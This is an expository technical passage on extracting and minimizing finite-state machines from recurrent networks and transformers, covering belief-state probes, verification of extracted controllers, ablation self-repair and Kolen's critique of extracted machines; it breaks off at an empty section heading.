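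In Othello, a transformer trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board. One trained on synthetic games did well on both compression and distinction. Varied data may help because the same continuations then more often follow different routes to a state. In van Rossem and Saxe's model of recurrent networks, this encourages merging. But the taxi datasets also differed in size, with 2.9 million sequences of shortest routes and 91 million random walks, so variety may not be the only cause.

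Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a unique answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The paper's text says that no model scored above 0.40 on compression, but its results list 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

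### What models lump together

In a follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which inputs a trained model treats as similar when it learns something new. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other inputs. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

One score measures how consistently the model makes the same prediction for inputs in the same state, and another measures how well its predictions separate inputs in different states. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

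In the simplest task, a walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay put, but cannot step off either end. The transformer's top prediction was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states. The other four architectures, all recurrent or state-space models, did better on both. The LSTM, a common recurrent design, did best, with 0.78 and 0.92.

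In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same architecture without earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves did not make the transformer more likely to use the board as a state when it learned a new task.

The models tended to lump together states with the same legal next moves. For example, the three middle positions on the line all allow every move, but they are not equivalent, because moving left twice is legal from the third position but not from the second. If we treat the set of legal moves as a state's output, Moore's procedure starts with this same grouping. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 at separating boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at separating boards with different ones. All five architectures showed such a gap on both tasks.

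The models cannot have lost these distinctions altogether. A transformer that no longer distinguished the middle positions would soon predict a step off the end of the line, which this one did not do. The information was still available from the context, but the model made limited use of it when learning the new labels. The test therefore shows only the distinctions that the model uses in further training, which are not all the distinctions it makes in its original task.

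The newest language models in the follow-up are o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. In a smaller test, they had to infer the gravitational force along a planet's orbit from 10 of 450 values, without being told what the values represented. Most of their predictions were poor, but the task has no finite set of states, so the result has little bearing on minimal machines.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

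Probes give a more favourable picture of what transformers represent. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An ideal observer who knows the machine keeps a belief state, a list of probabilities for its hidden states. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, the belief after token $x$ is

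$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the probabilities in the numerator, so dividing by this total makes the new belief sum to one.

Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. Suppose a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and the observer doesn't know where in the cycle it started. After "01", the observer knows that the random bit is next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is therefore 50% in both cases. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second.

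For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so the map could not have produced it from arbitrary data.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between beliefs in the network fit the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but fit differences in next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need for the next token but would need later.

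These distinctions could be read only from all the layers together, and the final layer represented them poorly. The architecture helps explain this, because the final layer's activation is used only for the next prediction and is not available to later positions. A method that extracts states only from the activation just before unembedding, where Adriaensen and Maene locate the state, could therefore merge two histories that require different outputs later.

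*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the experiments to recurrent networks and to processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. Some of these processes can still be described compactly using the mathematics of quantum states, or a more general form that, like Rosas and colleagues' generalised transducers, doesn't require ordinary probabilities over states. Transformers and recurrent networks both represented the belief states of these compact models almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99.

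Riechers and colleagues use "minimal" to describe the number of dimensions in these representations, not the number of states. The fractal process has infinitely many belief states in only two dimensions, so a network that represents them exactly also has infinitely many states.

As with the decoders for recurrent networks, a successful probe doesn't rule out redundant memory, which could lie in the other 62 of the 64 dimensions. In a relevant comparison, Riechers and colleagues tried to decode the beliefs of an approximate model that predicts from the last three tokens. For a process with four possible tokens, such a model has $4^3 = 64$ states. The fit was much worse, with $R^2$ values between 0.42 and 0.56.

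This fit should have been good if the networks had stored the last three tokens in a linearly readable form, so they seem either to have dropped some details of recent history or to have stored them in a more complicated form. The result suggests some compression, but it doesn't show that histories that lead to the same belief produce the same activation.

Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs or updates them by the rule above. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect that the full set of beliefs would not fit into a transformer's activations without compression.

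### Tracking a state without stepping through it

Researchers have to change a model's activations to find out which ones it uses. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) changed the activations of transformers that had learned to track objects through a series of rearrangements, in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* The minimal machine for five objects has 120 states, one for each possible order.

They ran a model on a sequence, changed the first rearrangement, and ran it again while copying in some activations from the original run. If the original answer returned, the copied activations carried information that the model used. They repeated this at different layers and added probes to compare the model with several possible algorithms.

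The models learned one of two methods, and did not appear to apply the rearrangements one at a time. In the first method, each layer combines neighbouring blocks, so a position holds the joint effect of the last two rearrangements after one layer, four after two layers and eight after three. Four layers are enough for 16 rearrangements, whereas applying one rearrangement per layer would take about 16. In the second method, the model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then finds the exact order by combining blocks.

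Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, although Li, Guo and Andreas could steer the outcome with an intermediate training task. The second method was sometimes less reliable on long sequences.

A model that combines blocks of inputs may need more internal distinctions than the minimal machine has states. For example, a lamp with the inputs "on", "off" and "leave" has a minimal machine with two states, but a block of inputs can have three effects, since it can turn the lamp on, turn it off or leave it as it was. A network that summarises the block before taking the lamp's earlier state into account has to distinguish all three. Tracking the order of five objects doesn't require extra distinctions, because there are 120 possible orders and 120 possible effects. In general, blocks of inputs can have up to $n^n$ different effects on a machine with $n$ states, so distinctions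 that look redundant in a state diagram could be useful to a transformer.

### What a test for minimal state would need

Output tests show which histories a model treats differently, and probes show what information its activations contain. Neither method can rule out duplicate internal states, so neither can establish that a transformer has a minimal state. Van Rossem and Saxe's count of hidden activations is more direct evidence and shows no sign of a minimal state, but it covers only one small network.

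A stronger test would first check whether the minimal state determines the activations at a chosen layer and position, which is the reverse half of Mikulik and colleagues' two-way comparison. Researchers could then swap those activations between histories that share a minimal state and see whether any later output changes. If the activations differ but the swap has no effect, the extra distinctions at that layer and position are redundant. The swap would have to cover every activation that later positions can read, because otherwise the transformer could recover the difference from the activations that weren't swapped.

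## What redundant states cost an explanation

Redundant states make a policy harder to describe, check, change or compare with another, but they do not make it perform worse. The four-state parity machine, for example, is right as often as the two-state one. Researchers have measured only part of this added difficulty. They have shown that larger controllers take longer to check and that networks trained on the same task can differ internally. The extra work of labelling states follows from arithmetic, while the claim that duplicate states are harder to edit rests on a logical argument that experiments on language models support only loosely.

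### Fewer examples for each state

To label a state, a researcher collects recorded situations in which the policy was in that state and looks for what they have in common. If 10,000 recorded situations are spread evenly over 10 states, the researcher has 1,000 examples of each state, but only five if they are spread over 2,000 states.

With only five examples per state, it is easy to see a pattern that isn't there. If a feature is present in half of all situations and is unrelated to the policy's memory, such as whether the score is even, the chance that five independent examples all have it or all lack it is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$. About 125 of the 2,000 states would therefore seem to track it perfectly. Someone who tried 20 such features on a single state would find that, on average, 1.25 of them fit all five examples. With 1,000 examples per state, such coincidences almost never happen.

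Chance can also give duplicates different labels. Suppose a researcher labels each of two equivalent states with the feature value most common among its five examples. The two labels will disagree half the time, and the diagram will then show a distinction that makes no difference to the policy's behaviour.

Extra states also leave more of the transition table empty. With 50 observation symbols, a machine with 2,000 states has 100,000 entries, and 10,000 steps can fill at most a tenth of them. A ten-state machine has 500 entries, so the same 10,000 steps average 20 per entry. When entries are blank, there can be several different smallest machines, as in the lamp example.

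One remedy is to record more steps. Two million steps would give each of the 2,000 states 1,000 examples. But in deterministic games like those in the Atari studies, further recordings can be identical to earlier ones and add nothing.

The other remedy is to minimize the machine first and pool the examples of equivalent states. If the 2,000 states reduce to 10 groups of 200 duplicates, each group again has 1,000 examples. Redundant states therefore make labelling hardest for researchers who want to explain the raw states. Nobody appears to have measured how much time or accuracy these researchers lose in practice.

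### More combinations to check

Formal verification means calculating whether a system meets a requirement, rather than estimating it from trial runs. For a policy, the requirement might be to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle at least 90% of the time. This calculation is hard for a recurrent network because its hidden state can take infinitely many values. Researchers therefore replace the network with a finite-state controller, which has a limited number of memory nodes. The controller may choose its actions and its next node at random.

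The method also needs a model of the environment, with a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. In the version that Hudák and colleagues use, the controller and the environment together move from one pair of environment state and memory node to the next with probability

$$P(s', n' \mid s, n) = \eta(n' \mid n, z)\sum_a \delta(a \mid n, z)\,T(s' \mid s, a).$$

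Here $z$ is what the agent observes in state $s$, $\delta$ gives the probability of each action, and $\eta$ gives the probability of each next node. An environment with $S$ states and a controller with $M$ nodes have up to $S \times M$ state-node pairs. A program called a model checker solves a system with one equation for each pair.

For example, an environment with 10,000 states and a controller with 2,479 nodes, which is within the range of the raw machines for Boxing, can produce up to 24.8 million state-node pairs. With an eight-node controller, the maximum is 80,000. The actual numbers may be lower because some pairs never occur.

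Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extract controllers for this purpose. Their method has five steps:

1. Solve an easier version of the task, in which the agent sees the full state of the environment, and record sequences of observations and actions.
2. Train a recurrent network to predict the actions from the observations.
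3. Turn the network into a controller by quantized bottleneck insertion.
4. Combine the controller with the environment and calculate the probability that it meets the requirement.
5. If the probability is too low, find the pairs from which the controller does badly. If its actions there are close to random, generate more training data for those situations. If they are definite, allow the controller more memory.

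In the smallest example, three of the five environment states look identical to the agent. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the goal with probability one third. Its choices are definite but wrong, so the method adds memory. A two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the 90% requirement.

More memory helps only up to a point. Carr and colleagues compared controllers with two and eight nodes on a task where an agent crosses a grid and has to avoid a moving obstacle:

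| Grid | Memory nodes | Combined states | Time (seconds) | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 13,373 | 47 | 0.92 |
| 4 × 4 | 8 | 53,477 | 85 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 33,357 | 160 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 5 | 8 | 133,413 | 253 | 0.92 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 475,053 | 1,185 | 0.83 |
| 10 × 10 | 8 | 1,900,197 | 1,489 | 0.83 |

Quadrupling the number of nodes quadrupled the number of combined states and increased the time taken by 26% to 80%, with no visible gain in success. This directly measures the extra states and time that surplus memory adds, but Carr and colleagues wrote the controllers' memory rules by hand, so the sizes don't come from a trained network. Equal success rates also don't prove that the extra nodes are redundant, since two controllers can succeed equally often while acting differently.

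On small problems, other steps took longer than model checking. In one run on the 5 × 5 grid with an extracted controller, training the network took 206 of the 312 seconds and model checking took about 2. The share of time spent on extracting, building and checking grew with the size of the environment. On a 40 × 40 grid, the method ran out of time, mainly because building and checking the combined model took too long.

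The performance of extracted controllers usually levelled off at a memory limit between six and eight. Carr and colleagues use one symbol for both the number of memory nodes and the number of three-valued units in the quantizer, so some of these controllers may have had more than eight nodes.

Larger memories also needed more training data. With few training sequences, controllers with more memory acted more arbitrarily at the problem states than smaller ones did, choosing among actions with nearly equal probabilities, but with many sequences they acted less arbitrarily.

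Minimizing a controller before the check can avoid much of the extra work caused by redundant states, since equivalent nodes give the same probability of success from the same environment state. This works best when each node always takes the same action. A controller that chooses at random may go left with probability 0.71 in one node and 0.70 in another. Exact minimization cannot merge these two nodes, even though the difference may not matter.

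### Small controllers from reinforcement learning

Carr and colleagues take their training data from an agent that sees everything, so the data never include actions taken to gain information. This hurt their controllers on a task where a rover must test rocks before deciding whether to drill. Hudák and colleagues instead train the network by reinforcement learning, using only the observations the policy will have. They then fit a controller to about a million recorded steps in one of two ways.

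The first method, Alergia, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose later actions are not statistically different. The data determine the size of the controller. The second method trains another network that must choose one of a fixed number of memory nodes at each step. The user sets the maximum number of nodes, and Hudák and colleagues chose three for these tasks. The table shows averages over ten runs, where higher values are better. The controllers' values are calculated exactly, while the networks' values are estimated from simulation.

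| Task | Environment states | Network | Alergia (nodes) | Limit of three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Network | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The three-node controllers did about as well as the larger ones, and in the worst case Alergia's controllers took six times as long to verify. Both methods clearly beat a conventional planner that builds controllers directly from the model on four of these five tasks, but the planner did better on a rock-sampling task. Hudák and colleagues could not get Carr and colleagues' method to run, so there is no direct comparison with it.

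The researchers chose the limit of three memory nodes, so the results don't show that three is the minimum. Unlike a Moore machine, these controllers choose actions from the node and the current observation together. Evade has about 158,000 possible observations, so its controller can have up to about 474,000 combinations of node and observation. Such a controller is easy to verify, but a person could not read it as a three-state diagram.

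The memory limit can also be too tight. In a harder test, each policy had to work in hundreds or thousands of variants of an environment. On one of these tasks, the gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues replaced the fitted model's discrete memory with continuous values, the model matched the network again, so the memory limit had caused the gap.

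The guarantees in both lines of work cover only the controller, so a larger controller that imitates the network more closely still gives no guarantee about the network itself.

### Editing one copy of a condition

Someone who understands a policy may also want to change it, or to test an explanation by changing part of the policy and watching what happens. Duplicate states make both harder. Suppose a robot looks for a key and then walks to a door. It opens the door if it has a key and knocks if it doesn't.

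| State | Action | Next on drawer key | Next on hook key | Next on door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | search | $K_1$ | $K_2$ | Knock |
| $K_1$ | walk | $K_1$ | $K_1$ | Open |
| $K_2$ | walk | $K_2$ | $K_2$ | Open |

The robot stops after opening or knocking. $K_1$ and $K_2$ both mean "has a key" and are equivalent. Suppose a researcher wants the robot to knock even when it has a key, and redirects $K_1$'s door arrow from Open to Knock. The robot now knocks if it found its key in the drawer, but still opens the door if it took the key from the hook.

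If only 10% of keys come from the drawer, the edit changes 10% of the episodes in which the robot has a key. A researcher who did not know about $K_2$ could conclude that the memory of having a key matters little. One who tested the edit only on drawer keys would think it had worked completely. In the minimized machine, a single edit changes every episode in which the robot has a key.

The same can happen inside a recurrent network. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are separate regions of the hidden space, a change that moves vectors from the first region to the "no key" region may affect vectors in the second differently. This follows from how such machines work, but none of the experiments described here measures how often it misleads researchers.

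A related difficulty in language models is self-repair. Researchers often test a component by ablating it, which means switching it off or replacing its output. In self-repair, other components compensate for the ablation, so the model's output changes less than it would if they had not.

In a standard test, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers measure how far the model's raw score, or logit, for "Mary" exceeds the one for "John". In GPT-2 small, an early language model, three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in the text.

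Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads changes the margin by only 0.28 of its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Someone who removed components one at a time would underestimate how much both groups matter.

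Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups.

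The amount of repair varies between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the name from six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the removals so that each model lost roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the margin. In the smallest model, the margin rose by 0.07, but it fell by 0.73 when they held the main compensating heads at their original outputs. In the largest model, it fell by 0.58 when the other heads could respond and by 1.02 when the main compensating heads were held fixed. An ablation would therefore suggest that the removed heads did nothing in the small model but would reveal most of their contribution in the large one. This comparison covers one task with sentences built from templates.

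### Where the comparison with self-repair breaks down

Self-repair shows that changing one part of a network can give a wrong impression of what that part does. The heads of a language model all process the same sentence, so one head can respond to the loss of another within a single run. This is weak evidence about duplicate states, because a machine is in only one state at a time. When the robot is in $K_1$, $K_2$ is not active and cannot compensate for an edit, so the edit works on this history but fails on others.

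A component can also compensate without being a copy of the one removed. In Gupta and colleagues' smallest model, much of the repair came from heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to produce. With the retrieval heads removed, these heads had less to suppress, which alone offset about 73% of a 0.5-logit loss in one test. In the largest model, this effect offset only about 10%.

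Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. Instead of deleting a signal, they vary its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (no information) to −1 (reversed), in models that judge whether a statement is true. They find that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

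$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative if the component works against the signal. Weakening the signal then weakens the component's opposition, and the output partly recovers. A spare component that switched on only when the signal was lost would give a line that is flat at first and then rises.

Across four models, 68 of the 81 components that the signal could reach had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the signal could reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

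Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the share of negative slopes may not be typical. Other mechanisms may also be involved, since the three heads in the name task did not follow the law. Still, their results are a reason not to treat self-repair as proof that a model stores the same information twice. Better evidence about duplicate states would come from editing one of two equivalent states in a recurrent policy and testing the policy on histories that pass through each.

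### Comparing networks with the same behaviour

Duplicates also make it harder to tell whether two networks use the same method. Suppose one parity network counts ones in cycles of four and another in cycles of six. The first network's state for a count of 0 covers the counts 0, 4, 8 and so on, which the second network puts in its states for 0, 4 and 2. Every even state of one network thus overlaps with every even state of the other, and the same is true of the odd states.

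No state of the first network matches a single state of the second. A researcher who labelled the states of both would have two correct descriptions with no labels in common. The only distinction the networks share is between odd and even, which is also the only one the minimal machine makes. Minimizing both networks would show that they do the same task, but not that they count differently.

Research on how trained networks differ began by comparing their geometry and dynamics rather than counting their states. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained thousands of networks on tasks inspired by neuroscience. The geometry of the hidden vectors varied greatly between architectures, but the arrangement of fixed points (hidden vectors where a network can stay at rest) and the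 transitions between them were often the same. This arrangement resembles a state diagram, so the study suggests that networks can share a coarse description while differing in detail.

Even networks with the same architecture can differ at the coarse level. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions to the same tasks, and sorts those solutions into a handful of types. The networks gave identical outputs during training but may give different outputs on other inputs. Some of their internal differences could be necessary for those different outputs, so only differences that never affect an output count as redundant.

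More recently, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed different internal structures, although one feature of how they produced a slow rhythm largely persisted across training runs. It concludes that researchers need several runs to separate robust features from accidents of a single run. This applies to extracted machines too, since a state that appears in one network but not in others trained the same way is weak evidence about what the task requires.

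Ordinary training may also reveal only some of the possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each one if a linear function can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved the same tasks but held information in patterns of activity that changed over time instead of in fixed points. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions.

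This could greatly affect the number of states. Suppose a network must remember one of two cues for 20 steps, and a signal to act may come at any time. A network that holds each cue at a fixed point needs two hidden vectors for the wait, while a network whose activity keeps changing could use 40, one for each combination of cue and step. If the elapsed time never affects an action, these 40 vectors belong to two minimal states, and a raw machine could have 20 times as many states as the minimal machine with the same behaviour. None of these studies counted states this way, so they show that networks differ internally but not how much of the difference is redundancy.

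### When extra states are worth keeping

A state that is redundant for behaviour can still help explain the network. In the key example, $K_1$ and $K_2$ record where the robot found its key. A reader needs that distinction to tell whether the robot remembers where it has been, though not to tell when it opens the door. Other duplicates may record the phase of a task, and Danesh and colleagues preferred raw machines partly because merged states hid such differences.

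Route information can also help explain a failure. Equivalent memory nodes have the same chance of failure from the same environment state, so merging them does not affect a safety calculation, but separate nodes can show which route usually leads the agent into a dangerous state. The distinction could also matter after further training. If a developer trained the robot only on drawer keys, $K_1$ could change while $K_2$ stayed the same, and the two would no longer be equivalent. None of the studies above measures these benefits, so the case for them rests on argument, as does the claim about the effort of labelling.

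A researcher can test the description of an extra state on new recordings before keeping that state in an explanation. For example, "found the key in the drawer" should predict when the robot enters $K_1$ in episodes the researcher did not use to write the description. If it does, the state records something about the robot's past. If no description predicts better than chance, the split may come from the quantizer's rounding or from some detail nobody has thought to test, and showing the state separately adds work for the reader without adding information.

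## What minimization shows about a network and what it hides

Minimizing an extracted machine lets a researcher pool examples, shorten safety checks and compare policies. But the minimized diagram describes only the policy's behaviour and omits the internal structure the network developed during training.

### Behaviour alone determines the minimal machine

Suppose two recurrent networks choose the same action after every input sequence, and a researcher extracts a finite machine from each. Each machine has no missing transitions and reproduces its network's behaviour exactly. Myhill-Nerode equivalence depends only on outputs, so it sorts histories into the same classes for both networks. Minimization leaves one state for each class, so the two minimal machines can differ only in the names of their states.

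Anything a reader can learn from the minimal machine could therefore also be learned from the network's inputs and outputs. The L\* algorithm, for example, builds a minimal machine without access to any hidden vectors. Marzouk notes that the classical algorithms for identifying an automaton rely heavily on Myhill-Nerode equivalence.

Minimizing the machines extracted from parity networks gives the same two states, Even and Odd, whether the networks count in cycles of two, four or a thousand. A single minimal machine is not guaranteed when transitions are missing, which is why a Pong policy could look memoryless in one analysis and open-loop in another.

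### What the minimal machine does establish

A minimal machine makes it easy to see some facts about behaviour that are hard to see in recordings of a policy, such as whether the behaviour requires memory. If the next state depends only on the observation and not on the current state, the observation alone determines the action, and a policy without memory could behave the same way. In the parity machine, a 1 leads from Even to Odd and from Odd to Even, so every correct network has to remember something.

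This test does not show whether a particular network uses its memory. A network may store information that never affects its actions, or it may use memory to choose an action that the current observation alone would determine.

By the labelling argument, any network with the same behaviour must also have at least as many different hidden vectors as the minimal machine has states.

Minimal machines also show whether two policies are equivalent. The method is to start both machines in their initial states, feed them the same inputs, and note which pairs of states occur together. If the outputs agree in every pair, the machines are equivalent. Here is the comparison for the altered four-state machine, which sticks after three ones, and the correct parity machine:

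| Ones read | Altered machine | Parity machine | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Even | 0, 0 |
| 1 | B | Odd | 1, 1 |
| 2 | C | Even | 0, 0 |
| 3 | D | Odd | 1, 1 |
| 4 | D | Even | 1, 0 |

The mismatch also gives a sequence, 1111, on which to test the networks. If the networks produce the same output on it, at least one of the machines describes its network incorrectly.

### Reading the raw states inside a minimal state

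Minimization assigns each reachable raw state to a minimal state. A researcher who keeps this assignment can recover the structure that the minimal diagram leaves out.

Counting the raw states in each minimal state doesn't show what distinguishes those raw states. For example, one parity machine counts ones modulo 4, while another tracks parity and the last symbol. Both have two raw states for each minimal state. In the second machine, E0 and E1 are the states for an even count after a 0 and after a 1, and O0 and O1 are the corresponding states for an odd count.

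| | Counting in fours | Remembering the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Raw states within Even | A, C | E0, E1 |
| Where they lead on 0 | A, C | E0, E0 |
| Where they lead on 1 | B, D | O1, O1 |

Both machines have four raw states, two for each minimal state. In the first, A and C never lead to the same state, whatever inputs follow, so the network always preserves the difference between them. In the second, E0 and E1 lead to the same state after one more symbol of either kind.

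To interpret a machine with redundant states, a researcher can take two raw states that minimization merges and run the machine from each on the same inputs. If the two runs always reach the same raw state after a few steps, the difference between the starting states is a temporary trace of earlier input, like the separate states for short histories in van Rossem and Saxe's networks. If the runs never reach the same state, the difference is a lasting record of something, and comparing the histories that lead to each starting state may show what it is.

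### Kolen's illusory machines

This reading assumes that the raw states belong to the network and are not products of the extraction method. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that this assumption is unsafe. Extraction methods group nearby hidden vectors, but nearby vectors are not equivalent if they lead to different outputs later, as they may.

Kolen's example is a recurrent network with three hidden units. It outputs A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 hidden vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the vectors lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. A clustering method would have treated the 1,000 starting vectors as one state.

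One of Kolen's simpler systems is easy to check by hand. A number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and loses its whole part. The output is A below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. Two nearby starting values give the following sequences:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
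| Second value | 0.101 | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.808 | 0.616 | 0.232 | 0.464 | 0.928 | 0.856 |
| Outputs | A, A | A, A | B, B | C, C | B, B | A, A | B, B | C, C | B, C |

Making the starting values a thousand times closer would delay the split by only about ten steps. A machine extracted from such a system looks random, because the same state sometimes has one successor and sometimes another. Kolen thinks it is probably intractable to distinguish a random system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

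Kolen's other argument concerns the choice of measurement. In his example, a wheel with a white dot turns at a constant speed, and an observer records at regular intervals whether the dot is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn produces a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. No finite-state machine can accept exactly the strings that wheels of all speeds produce, because it would need unlimited memory to count the r's. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce strings that belong to an even more complex class of languages. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines whether a system counts as a finite-state machine.

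The wheel example is the weaker objection to machines extracted from policies, because the task fixes the policy's actions and a researcher cannot redefine the outputs as Kolen's observer does. The researcher still chooses how to divide the hidden space and, if the inputs are images, the observations, so the objection does apply to raw states and observation symbols.

The chaotic network is a more serious problem, but by Casey's theorem, a network that performs a finite-state task correctly despite a little noise must keep the vectors of different minimal states apart. In such a network, unlike Kolen's, vectors that differ by less than the noise cannot lead to different outputs. Chaos could still occur within a minimal state, where nearby vectors might pass through different raw states without affecting any action. The raw machine would then be unreliable even though the minimal one was correct.

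Quantized bottleneck insertion removes the apparent randomness by replacing the hidden vector with a code at every step. Small differences disappear before they can grow, and the same memory and observation codes always lead to the same next code. Koul and colleagues consider this an advantage over earlier methods, which produced a separate machine that served only as a proxy for the network.

However, this consistency is a property of the quantized network. If the original network is chaotic, rounding changes its path, so the machine describes a different system that may not act the same way. Kolen objected similarly to earlier networks with built-in discrete states, whose hidden vectors clustered because of the activation function. He accepted extraction as a way to design a finite-state machine if the engineer discards the network afterwards.

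### Raw counts depend on the quantizer

For the sixth Tomita grammar, Koul and colleagues extracted 100 raw states with the smaller quantizer and 518 with the larger one. Both counts came from the same network, so neither can be its true number of states. The minimized counts, 12 and 11, are much closer because the two quantized networks behaved almost alike. The invariance argument would guarantee equal counts only if the behaviour were identical.

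In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract machines by merging states from recorded runs. They first divide real-valued inputs into regions. If two recorded sequences pass through the same regions but end with different outputs, the division is too coarse. This check cannot reveal a division that is too fine, because splitting a region never creates a conflict. Similarly, a drop in performance can reveal that a quantizer is too coarse, but a quantizer that records meaningless differences can still reproduce the policy perfectly.

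### Why small errors prevent merging

For the sixth grammar, Slimi and colleagues obtained a machine with three states, the correct number. They report that it agreed with the network on 100% of test strings, although the network was only 99.89% accurate. If the machine is correct, the comparison must not have included any strings that the network got wrong. A machine that matches the network exactly has to reproduce even its rare errors. As in the altered four-state machine, one wrong arrow can make every state necessary, even in a much larger machine. For example, a parity machine that counts ones in a cycle of 100 reduces to two states. If one arrow is changed so that a 1 in the last state leads back to that state instead of to the start, all 100 states become necessary, because each is a different number of ones away from the first error. Yet the changed machine makes no errors on strings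 of up to 50 symbols, the longest that Koul and colleagues used for the Tomita grammars.

One remedy is to merge states that are nearly equivalent. Slimi and colleagues represent each state by a vector and measure the angle $\theta$ between the vectors of two states. They merge the states if $1 - \cos\theta$ is below a threshold and the states either both accept or both reject. The merged state's vector is the centre of the smallest box that contains the hidden vectors of both states.

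Approximate similarity is not transitive, so the result can depend on the order of the mergers. Suppose three states have representative vectors of equal length at angles of 0°, 20° and 40°, and the threshold is 0.1. Neighbouring vectors have a score of about 0.06, so either neighbouring pair can merge. The outer two have a score of 0.23, so they cannot merge. If the first two merge, the new representative is at 10°, which is 30° from the third vector. Their score is 0.13, so the third state stays separate. If the second and third merge first, the first state stays separate instead.

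As in the lamp example, the smallest machine is no longer unique. Two networks with the same behaviour can also give different approximate machines, because their hidden vectors have different angles. An approximate machine therefore depends on the network and the merging procedure as well as the behaviour.

Small differences can also add up when states are compared by outputs instead of angles. If states $a$ and $b$ disagree on 1% of continuations and $b$ and $c$ disagree on another 1%, $a$ and $c$ may disagree on 2%. In a chain of 51 such states, the two ends may disagree on half of all continuations. Researchers who merge states approximately should therefore test the final machine against the network, as well as checking each merger.

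### Branches that the recordings miss

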